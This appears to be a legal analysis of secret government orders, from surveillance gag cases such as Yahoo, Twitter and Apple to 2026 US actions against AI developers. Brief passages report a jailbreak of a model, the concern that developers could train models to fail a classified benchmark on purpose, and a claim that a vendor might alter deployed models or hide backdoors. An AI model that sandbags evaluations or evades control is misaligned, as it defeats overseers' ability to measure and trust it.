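Courts decide only live disputes. If an order expires or the government withdraws it, the case usually becomes moot, and the judges dismiss it without deciding whether the order was lawful. TSA's cybersecurity directives last about a year, so one can expire before a court rules. Canadian National dealt with this by challenging the replacements too. A court may also hear a dispute over an expired order if such orders are always too short-lived to litigate and the same company can expect another. If a company still owes a fine under an expired order, the dispute remains live.

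To end a case by stopping the conduct being challenged, the government must show that it is not reasonably likely to resume it. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had taken an American off the No-Fly list and stated that they would not put him back on it based on the information they then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because the statement did not rule out listing him again for similar conduct in the future.

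A challenger may not be able to tell whether the government has replaced a secret order. Before dismissing the case, a judge could require the government to file a sworn statement about any replacement, under seal if necessary.

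## Whether a company may speak about an order it has received

An order can require a company to keep it secret as well as to carry it out. The company may then have to contest the order without telling customers, competitors or legislators that there is a dispute. American courts accept such bans on disclosure if the government can justify them to a judge, but they disagree about who has to go to court first. Nearly all the case law concerns surveillance, where disclosure could warn the person being watched. That reason for secrecy applies only partly to an order about security measures.

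### Yahoo in the surveillance court

The Protect America Act of August 2007 let the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence order communications companies to help monitor people believed to be abroad, without a separate warrant for each target. Yahoo received such directives. "We refused to comply with what we viewed as unconstitutional and overbroad surveillance," its general counsel, Ron Bell, wrote years later (Feeney, 2014, *Yahoo faced huge fines for ignoring government data demands*). The government then asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, to compel the company to comply (*In re Directives to Yahoo!, Inc*, 2014).

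That court ruled against Yahoo on 25 April 2008. ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014), written by the company's lawyers, describes what followed. The lawyers could not inspect the ruling until 29 April, and even then they could not take notes. They got a copy on 5 May, and the government demanded to know that same day whether Yahoo would comply. Yahoo appealed and asked for the ruling to be suspended in the meantime. The government asked the court to hold Yahoo in contempt and fine it at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. The lawyers calculated that the fines would exceed $25 million in the first month and $400 million in the second.

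The Director of National Intelligence, Michael McConnell, also told the court that a stay "could cause great harm to the United States". Yahoo's lawyers did not see his declaration until 2014. The court refused the stay, and Yahoo complied under threat of contempt while its appeal was pending, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. The surveillance was already under way when the appeal judges ruled, so a victory for Yahoo could not have undone it.

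On appeal, the government gave the judges a classified appendix much longer than the file it shared with Yahoo. The company's lawyers could not read any of it, even in summary, although the national security blog emptywheel (2014) noted that their lead counsel, Marc Zwillinger, apparently held a Top Secret clearance. The appendix contained the official certifications behind the directives, the rules for handling Americans' data, and a January 2008 decision in which the surveillance court had reviewed the government's procedures under a very deferential standard. When Yahoo raised a new argument during the appeal, the government replied in a Top Secret brief filed for the judges alone, the Department of Justice's *Ex Parte Supplemental Brief for Respondent* (2014).

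The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals from the surveillance court, upheld the directives on 22 August 2008. It held that the government did not need a warrant for this kind of foreign intelligence surveillance, and that the surveillance was reasonable because of "several layers of serviceable safeguards", as quoted in *U.S. threatened massive fine to force Yahoo to release data* (2014), a Washington Post report. But Yahoo had not been able to read the documents that set out many of those safeguards. The government also assured the judges that it kept no database of information collected incidentally about Americans who were not targets, and that there was "no evidence to the contrary". Yahoo had no right to demand documents or question witnesses, so it had little means of finding any.

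Yahoo did win one important argument. Both courts rejected the government's claim that the company could not object on behalf of its users' Fourth Amendment rights, and Congress later wrote a provider's right to bring such a challenge into law. Without that right, the people under surveillance would have had to bring the challenge themselves, and most would never have known that they could. A secret court can therefore rule against the government on a question of law. Yahoo was at a much greater disadvantage on the facts, because the judges had to rely on the government's account.

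### Six years of silence

The court published an unclassified version of its opinion in January 2009, according to ODNI's *Statement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence*, but did not identify Yahoo in it. Zwillinger could not say publicly that he had argued the case until the court lifted that part of the secrecy in June 2013, as his firm, ZwillGen, reported in *FISA Court of Review Issues Unsealing Order* (2013). The government had originally told the lawyers to expect to wait 25 years. It released about 1,500 pages in September 2014, after Edward Snowden's leaks had made the wider programme public, and was still producing redacted documents in 2016.

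The secrecy restricted Yahoo more than the government. With the court's permission, the government showed papers from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to comply, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*, citing the Washington Post. Those companies learned that Yahoo had lost, but they could not ask its lawyers which arguments had nearly succeeded or what they would do differently. At least one other company later fought a surveillance order in the same court. The public knows of that challenge only because the American Civil Liberties Union sued for the records. The company's name is still redacted in the opinion the ACLU obtained, which is described in its *This Secret Court Opinion Reveals Mystery Tech Firm Challenged NSA Surveillance Order*.

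### Who has to go to court over a gag

Yahoo contested the surveillance itself. Other companies have accepted that they must hand over data but claimed a free-speech right under the First Amendment to say they had received a demand. Most of these cases concern national security letters. The FBI uses these letters, which need no advance approval from a judge, to require phone and internet companies to provide records about a customer, but not the content of messages. It can add a nondisclosure order if a senior official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's life, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations.

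The companies relied on *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a system that required cinemas to get a censor's approval for every film. The Court thought a cinema owner would often give up on one film sooner than pay for a lawsuit, leaving the censor with the last word. It therefore required three safeguards:

- the censor may stop the speech only briefly before a judge considers the matter;
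- the judge must decide promptly;
- the censor must start the court case and prove that the restriction is justified.

In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York applied these safeguards to national security letters. The law at the time left it to the recipient to sue and required judges to treat certain official certifications of harm as conclusive. The appeals judges instead required the government to go to court once a recipient objected, and to show a good reason to expect harm. They suggested giving the recipient ten days to object, the government 30 days to file and the court 60 days to finish. This procedure suits a small internet provider, which can trigger judicial review by sending a letter rather than suing.

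Congress adopted much of this arrangement in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. If a recipient objects, the government has 30 days to apply to a court, but the court has no fixed deadline. The Ninth Circuit upheld the revised law in 2017 and reissued its ruling with amendments as *In re National Security Letter* (2022). The judges applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, because the gag forbids speech on a particular subject. Under this test, the government must show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work as well.

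The court upheld the law for three main reasons. The FBI must assess each recipient individually and may consider how many customers the recipient has, since naming a tiny provider could reveal the target. The statute lists the harms that justify silence. The government must also show a court that the gag is still necessary, so it should not outlast its purpose. According to Courthouse News, the FBI's duty to review gags periodically was also important to the 2017 ruling. The judges doubted that *Freedman* applied but did not have to decide, because they thought the statute provided all the safeguards *Freedman* requires.

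### Twitter's transparency report

The Ninth Circuit had to decide the point six years later. In April 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a draft report on the national security demands it had received in the second half of 2013. The government allowed companies to publish such figures only in wide bands, a rule the 2015 act later put into law. The narrowest bands cover 100 demands, and the lowest band always starts at zero, so a company that has received no demands cannot say so. Twitter wanted to publish exact numbers, or at least bands of 25 starting at one. The FBI refused in September but offered to let Twitter say that the demands affected only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of its users. Twitter sued four weeks later.

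The Ninth Circuit decided *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* in 2023, almost nine years after Twitter submitted its draft transparency report. In an opinion by Judge Daniel Bress, the court again applied strict scrutiny and again ruled for the government. An FBI official had said that exact figures on the orders Twitter received would show adversaries which services the government was watching and which were safe, and that changes over time would reveal where investigators were concentrating. The official also said that if Twitter published such figures, other companies would follow, and their combined reports would show the extent of American surveillance.

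Bress held that *Freedman*'s procedures did not apply, because Twitter wanted to reveal something it had learned from the government in confidence. He compared Twitter to a newspaper that obtains documents in a lawsuit and must keep them private under a court order. He also cited *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), in which the Supreme Court let a grand jury witness reveal his own testimony but left in place a ban on revealing what other witnesses had said.

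The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the newspaper got its documents by asking a court for help, whereas a company does not ask for a surveillance demand. The judges in *Doe* had also observed that grand juries are secret by nature, while a national security letter may or may not need secrecy. Bress replied, correctly, that courts had long accepted confidentiality rules for information the government provides, but this does not explain why the recipient should be the one to sue. His practical argument was better. Twitter, unlike a cinema owner with one film, had plenty of reason to sue and no trouble doing so, although the same might not be true of a smaller company.

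The court thought that ordinary procedures were fast enough and that the need to handle classified material justified the delay. It called the restraint before judicial review "relatively brief" because Twitter had sued so quickly. But Twitter could not publish its figures during the nine years of litigation, and by the end they were about a decade old. If a delay that long is acceptable, judicial review does little for a company that wants to join a current debate.

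The case also differs from *Grand Trunk* and *China Telecom*, where judges set the classified evidence aside. Bress wrote that his analysis depended "principally" on classified declarations. The trial judge had ordered the government to proceed with security clearances for two of Twitter's lawyers, and one of them, Lee Rubin, passed his background check. The government still refused to show him the declarations, arguing that representing a private company was not a governmental function. The appeals court agreed that due process did not require the government to show them, since Twitter could respond to unclassified versions. Judge Lawrence VanDyke, concurring, thought those versions were enough to decide the case. If so, the court could have ruled against Twitter without relying on evidence Twitter had not seen.

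The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) called the ruling a "new low in judicial deference" to classification, and the Supreme Court declined to review it. Who must start a case therefore depends partly on where the company sues and what it wants to reveal. Under the 2015 act, a recipient of a single national security letter anywhere in the country can make the government go to court, but a company in the western states that wants to publish more detailed totals has to sue.

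### Apple and the Home Secretary

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to keep or build a way for the authorities to access data. The company may not reveal the notice without permission. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice concerning its encrypted storage. Apple then withdrew its strongest encryption option, Advanced Data Protection, from British users. The Record noted that if the notice was the reason, Apple was not allowed to say so.

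Apple challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Secretary wanted even the existence of the case to stay secret and asked the tribunal to leave the hearing off its public list. The judges refused, writing in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025) that a hearing entirely in secret would be "a truly extraordinary step". They listed the hearing without naming the parties. On 7 April 2025 they ruled that the public could know who the parties were and, in outline, what the case was about, but they did not confirm that any notice existed.

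The government then reportedly replaced the notice with one aimed at British users, and the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed. Apple had to start again in July 2026. Meanwhile, a separate challenge by the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty had continued. The tribunal planned to decide that case on assumed facts so that it could hear legal arguments in public without anyone admitting that the notice was real.

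On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) confirmed that Apple has received a technical capability notice. The Home Secretary had argued that confirmation would damage national security. According to *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judges replied that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice and that Google's chatbot would give the answer. They found that ministers, senior officials or their advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers. The government had also let Apple brief senior American officials, though not Congress. The government said that leak inquiries had found no source, but gave no details of them.

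A court can test a claim of harm by asking what happened after an earlier disclosure. The Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out that the government had produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 ruling had caused any damage. Nobody had tested the claim so closely nine months earlier, when the information regulator let the Home Office refuse to say whether it held information about the notice (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The regulator applied a freedom of information exemption for matters involving the security services.

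As worded, the British test favours the government more than the American one. In 2025 the tribunal said it had to accept the Home Secretary's view of the danger unless that view was irrational or legally flawed, whereas the judges in Twitter's case applied strict scrutiny. Yet Apple won and Twitter lost, most likely because Apple's secret, unlike Twitter's, was already public. The comparison suggests that the wording of the test matters less than what the public already knows and how hard the judges press officials for evidence.

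Apple's victory concerns only the existence of the notice. The notice's details remain secret for now, and the tribunal has not decided whether it is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, much of it in public. On the day of the ruling, a government spokesperson publicly defended the notice, which ministers could have done almost two years earlier. The spokesperson said it "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies, according to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*.

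### Protecting an investigation and protecting a defence

The usual reason for keeping surveillance secret is that a target who learns of it will change phones or services. A security mandate normally has no such target. Foreign hackers already expect a railway to install updates and separate its networks, so learning that the government requires these measures helps them little. TSA announces its pipeline and rail directives, so it evidently sees little danger in people knowing they exist.

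An important exception is a defensive order that depends on an investigation that is still secret. Suppose the government has found an intruder in a company's network and orders the company to remove the intruder's software on a particular night. Announcing the order beforehand would let the intruder hide or destroy evidence, just as it would in a surveillance case.

The FBI's other argument, that details from many companies add up to a map, applies to defences more often. A list of every company under a directive also shows attackers which companies it doesn't cover. A deadline for repairing a named flaw helps attackers too, but usually only until companies repair it, whereas a surveillance method can stay useful for decades. A gag on a security order should therefore often be shorter than one on a surveillance order.

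Openness can also strengthen a defence, though it rarely helps an investigation. Suppliers may need to know about an order so that they can change their products, and outside experts may notice that a required measure will not work. Robert MacLean's disclosure, for example, got the air marshals' missions restored. Customers who learn of a security order are usually the people it is meant to protect, whereas telling customers about a surveillance order may alert its target.

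The British notice does not fit neatly into either group, because its purpose is access to data but it affects a security feature that millions of people use. Andrew Dwyer, a lecturer in information security whom Martin quotes, argued that such a notice is not like a live operation and should not get the same secrecy. He is right about the notice's existence, since Apple's customers could see that the feature had gone. There is a stronger case for keeping the technical details secret, because they could show an attacker how to get at the same data.

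The First Amendment would also apply to a gag on a security order, since the gag would forbid speech on one subject. The reasoning in the national security letter cases would support a gag that officials had justified for a particular company and would have to justify again later. It would provide less support for the rules on Sensitive Security Information, which cover every security directive automatically. The government would cite *Twitter* in response, since a directive is also information it provides in confidence.

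That answer would not cover what a company already knew. An operator that found a weakness in its own network before receiving an order would be more like the grand jury witness describing his own testimony. A court could uphold a ban on revealing the order and still let the operator warn its customers about the weakness, unless the warning would help an attacker. Some orders do not require silence, and a company can announce those. Anthropic made a public statement about the unpublished letter it received in June 2026.

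## Undisclosed orders and rules for AI developers in 2026

In 2026 the American government used an export-control letter, a review framework and a procurement ban to control advanced AI models, and it kept part of each secret. The public knew that all three existed, but officials cited a military danger in the letter without explaining it there, and they withheld the framework's text and tests. The Pentagon gave its reasons for the ban only after the affected company sued.

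### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The department told the company to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own employees, from using its newest and most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours, as the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to a customer's lawsuit cited in *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court brief by the nonpartisan campaign group Protect Democracy.

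Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter. Its Bureau of Industry and Security uses these letters to tell a named company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a specified export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model before. Anthropic could apply for a licence but had no realistic chance of getting one within the 90 minutes it had to comply.

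Anthropic announced the order, but the public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Rozenshtein, writing the day before, relied on Anthropic's description and could say only which law Commerce was "most likely" using. He was right about the general framework, but *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, describes the letter's choice of authority within it as odd. One provision that Commerce cited, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses and users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet the letter covered foreigners from every country, so a Canadian programmer needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence officer. The letter also did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models served. The other provision that Commerce cited, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls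 on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, made the government's reasons public. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a "jailbreak" of Fable, a way around its safeguards. Sacks thought the flaw was serious enough that the model could be used as a cyberweapon. By his account, officials turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

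Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor software flaws. It said the government already knew of those flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a program's code and fix what was wrong with it.

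Experts could have tested this disagreement, for example by giving GPT-5.5 the same code. Anthropic already knew roughly what worried officials, and if Sacks was right about the danger, there was a case for acting before finishing such a test. But urgency does not explain why Commerce did not publicly explain its evidence in the following days. Without that explanation, outsiders could not judge the suspicion that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated the order.

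The government mainly withheld its reasons for the June letter. The text was secret from the public for four days and was never secret from Anthropic. The letter set no threshold that another developer could apply to its own models, because it only named two products. Its existence could hardly have stayed secret once customers around the world lost access.

### Whether using a model is an export

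The legal objection to the letter is that a person who types a question into Claude may not be receiving an export. Under the export rules, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For an AI model, the clearest example of such technology would be its weights, the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Some of Anthropic's foreign employees may handle the weights, but ordinary users never see them because the model runs on servers that they reach over the internet.

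The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that the bureau's earlier statements count against it. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can "distil" a model by asking it vast numbers of questions and training a copy on the answers, something Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing. The essay replies that people can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner as a deemed export.

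Rozenshtein thought the government had a better argument about the models' answers. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some items used in cyberattacks are controlled. An answer that helped someone build one could therefore be an export. This would support blocking dangerous answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which was in dispute. He also pointed out that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law clearly covered such access.

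The government's case is therefore fairly strong for employees who handle model weights but weak for someone using Claude to draft a contract. Commerce did not state its legal theory in the letter, and it never had to do so later because Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued instead. The American company, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it asked the federal trial court in Washington to set the letter aside, and said it would seek a preliminary order to stop enforcement while the case continued. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a company that falls behind during a suspension may never catch up.

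Legion argued that using a model over the internet is not an export under the statute or the rules. It also relied on the principle that the government may not restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. Congress wrote that protection into a different statute, the one behind economic sanctions. The essay in the *Harvard Law Review* notes that the export rules have a parallel exception for widely distributed software, but a model that runs only on its maker's servers fits it awkwardly.

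Legion had a stronger basis for suing than many customers would. Its Canadian developers belonged to the group the letter named, and Anthropic evidently wanted to restore the service, so a victory would probably have helped. But the export statute's exemption from most of the APA left Legion few grounds on which to win. Anthropic stayed out of the case and, when asked about it, repeated that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly. A developer negotiating for its main product has good reason to avoid a lawsuit, but its absence leaves customers without the party best placed to contest the government's factual claims.

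The government first let an undisclosed group of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after the letter and one week after Legion sued, it lifted all the controls. Legion's case was then probably moot, because there was no order left to set aside. The federal government usually has 60 days to answer a complaint, so the restrictions ended well before its answer would have been due. Legion could have argued, as the man on the No-Fly list did in *Fikre*, that nothing prevented officials from doing the same thing again. The government could have replied that the dispute concerned one jailbreak in particular products.

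The shutdown also affected people whom the government had no evident reason to keep away from the models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, lost access while it was evaluating them. If the government had published a draft, even with a comment period of a few days, it might have added an exception for allied testers. An "is informed" letter goes only to the company that must obey it, so other people it affects have no chance to suggest exceptions.

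### What Executive Order 14409 made secret

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, a public order that disclaimed any new power to license AI models. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a secret test for powerful models and a voluntary framework for reviewing them.

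Section 3(a) of the order requires a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the cyber capabilities of AI models and determine the threshold at which one becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials. The order does not expressly classify the threshold, and it lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate". A developer might therefore learn that its model is covered but not how the agency measured it.

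The government has a reasonable case for classifying the benchmark. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to fail them on purpose, and a foreign government could learn which attacks American officials fear most. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps the details of its threat standard secret for similar reasons.

Section 3(b) publicly describes the framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. It can then give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order does not say that the framework should be classified.

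Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that the framework was complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went over the framework with a group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would receive the details. Another unnamed official told Axios that the White House did not have to "broadcast" something "to everyone" just because it was unclassified, and Protect Democracy later quoted the remark in court. Consulting three leading laboratories may produce a workable text, but smaller competitors, customers and independent testers have different interests, as airport workers did when TSA consulted only airports.

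Some of the contents leaked. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Other reports that Protect Democracy collected describe a 30-day review in a high-security environment, with a log of everyone who uses the model and limits on access even for the developer's own staff. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office responsible.

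The reported definition would be hard for a developer to apply because nobody has defined the standard a model must meet to be covered. TSA's rail directives, by contrast, give a revenue figure that a railway can compare with its own. A start-up could ask the government whether its model is covered, but it would then be entering the process before it knew the terms. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer, because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to. If so, secrecy would weaken the government's own programme.

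The framework's text and threshold are therefore both secret. Participating companies can see more of the framework than the public can, but most of them do not have access to the benchmark. The government has also withheld the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the arrangement.

### Whether the framework is voluntary

The government's best evidence that developers may refuse is section 3(c), which states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) likewise described participation as a choice. The companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). They may have had ordinary commercial reasons to agree, since a review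 could catch a dangerous flaw before release and selling first to approved infrastructure companies would still bring in revenue.

Critics doubt that a company can safely say no. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" in an interview with Semafor. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) goes further and says that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products.

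The timing gives the critics some support. On 26 June CNBC reported that OpenAI would limit its new models to trusted partners at the government's request. No public order required this, but Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline under the Commerce letter, so any developer could see that the government could stop a product within hours. Section 3(c) gives little protection against that, because it limits only what officials may infer from section 3. The order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, including export controls. It also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company that suffered for refusing a review could not sue on section 3(c) alone.

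However, the letter to Anthropic did not rest on Executive Order 14409, and the framework did not yet exist when OpenAI agreed to its limits. No public evidence shows that the government has blocked a release or punished a developer under the framework. Protect Democracy's claim is therefore stronger than its evidence. The framework's text could help settle the matter by showing whether a developer can leave partway through a review, or what happens if officials object to a release. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish the text. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

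### The lawsuit for the framework's text

On 7 August, Protect Democracy had asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, the names of participants and the legal authority for it, along with similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI. Only the Office of the National Cyber Director told the group within ten days whether it would expedite the request. The office said it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources.

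The group sued on 1 September in the federal trial court in Washington, in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*. It sought a preliminary injunction requiring the agencies, by the end of the month, to produce the records or justify withholding them. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records would lose their value within weeks, because new models were already going through review and a law that GOLD EAGLE relied on was about to expire. A California state senator was among those who gave supporting statements. The brief said that a state legislature was considering AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

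In mid-September the two sides reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. On 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a news site's summary of the government's letter and index, reports that officials found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page:

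| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | Classified information; a cybersecurity statute; internal and presidential communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Internal and presidential communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | Classified information; a cybersecurity statute; confidential business information |

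The claim that the framework contains classified information is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Both can be true if only part of the document is classified, or if officials classified it after the remark. But the government says it cannot separate out anything fit for release, so if only part is classified, it needs another reason to withhold the rest.

The exemption for internal communications looks like a weak reason to withhold the framework, because officials had declared the document complete and shown it to private companies. The Supreme Court's *Sears* ruling also stops agencies from using the exemption to hide legal interpretations they have adopted. The government could answer that a voluntary framework is not law, so its insistence that developers are free to refuse may also help it keep the text secret. Protect Democracy will have more difficulty defeating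 the national security claim, because judges rarely overrule classification decisions.

The government has a better reason for withholding the partners' names. It says it derived the names from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence, and a list of organisations with early access to a powerful model would be useful to thieves. Even without the names, the dates show that officials were already writing to laboratories about approved partners on 25 June, more than a month before they finished the framework.

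The index contains less about legal authority. The only record the government cites on the subject is the May draft order, which discusses the powers involved. Protect Democracy had asked what law supports the programme, but the published order refers only in general terms to the Constitution and the laws of the United States. That may be enough for a truly voluntary scheme, since an agency needs little authority to accept help, but it would not be enough for a compulsory one.

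The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the refusal came despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds in the documents it reviewed in early November. By then, Protect Democracy's proposed end-of-September deadline was more than a month past.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

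Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began over contractual limits on the use of Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

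On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk unless it agreed by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions, a step that would have treated the company as essential to national security. More than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that he was directing the designation and forbidding military contractors to do any business with the company.

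Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the department keep a supplier out of sensitive national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the use of the first in a federal trial court in California and the use of the second directly in the D.C. Circuit.

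### What Anthropic learned, and when

Anthropic had plenty of warning that the department disliked its terms, but hardly any notice of the security case against it. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not call the models unsafe. The letter that reached Anthropic on 4 March stated the conclusions that Claude presented a supply-chain risk and that no less intrusive measure would suffice. It took effect immediately and gave the company 30 days to appeal.

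The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic saw the memorandum only after it had sued. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its "redlines". He added that AI models are opaque and could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic had become increasingly hostile in the press.

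Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She applied the *Mathews* factors and found that the company had a strong interest at stake because the government had damaged its reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had put on the same list as DJI. The court had accepted Hesai's argument, which DJI did not make, that automatic exclusion from government contracts turns a damaging label into a loss the Constitution protects against.

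The risk of a mistake decided the due-process claim. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department tests each new version before use. The government offered nothing to contradict this and stopped defending its main theory. Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials had asked. Anthropic's answer is on record and removed the central reason for the designation, whereas the judges in *Jifry* and *Al Haramain* had to guess what the absent party might have said about the evidence.

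Lin also found no emergency that justified acting without advance notice. The department controlled when it would install any new model, and it had given itself six months to stop using Claude. On 4 March, the day the letter arrived, Michael was still negotiating and wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "we are very close here". Lin accepted that many designations under section 3252 will need no advance notice, because the supplier is a foreign adversary without constitutional rights or because the danger is urgent.

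The government pointed out that section 3252 lets it limit what it discloses. But it gave Lin no evidence that sensitive information had prevented it from notifying Anthropic, and it had filed its whole administrative record on the public docket. The Pentagon had therefore withheld its reasons from the company during the weeks when they mattered most, without any apparent need for secrecy. The designation's existence and the statutory test were public from the start.

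Lin also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and that a vendor's disagreement over contract terms did not fit the statute's definition of a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. The department conceded procedural errors, which she found were not harmless. She set aside the designation under section 3252 but stressed that the department remains free to choose another supplier.

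Defenders of the Pentagon think she undervalued a practical problem. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement by a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that the military faces uncertainty when a vendor it depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to refuse the contract, but a weaker one for barring every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic, as Hegseth's post did, or for withholding the security assessment from the company.

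### The opposite result in Washington

Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao of the D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the designation under section 4713. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes their order. The judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against judicial control over how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

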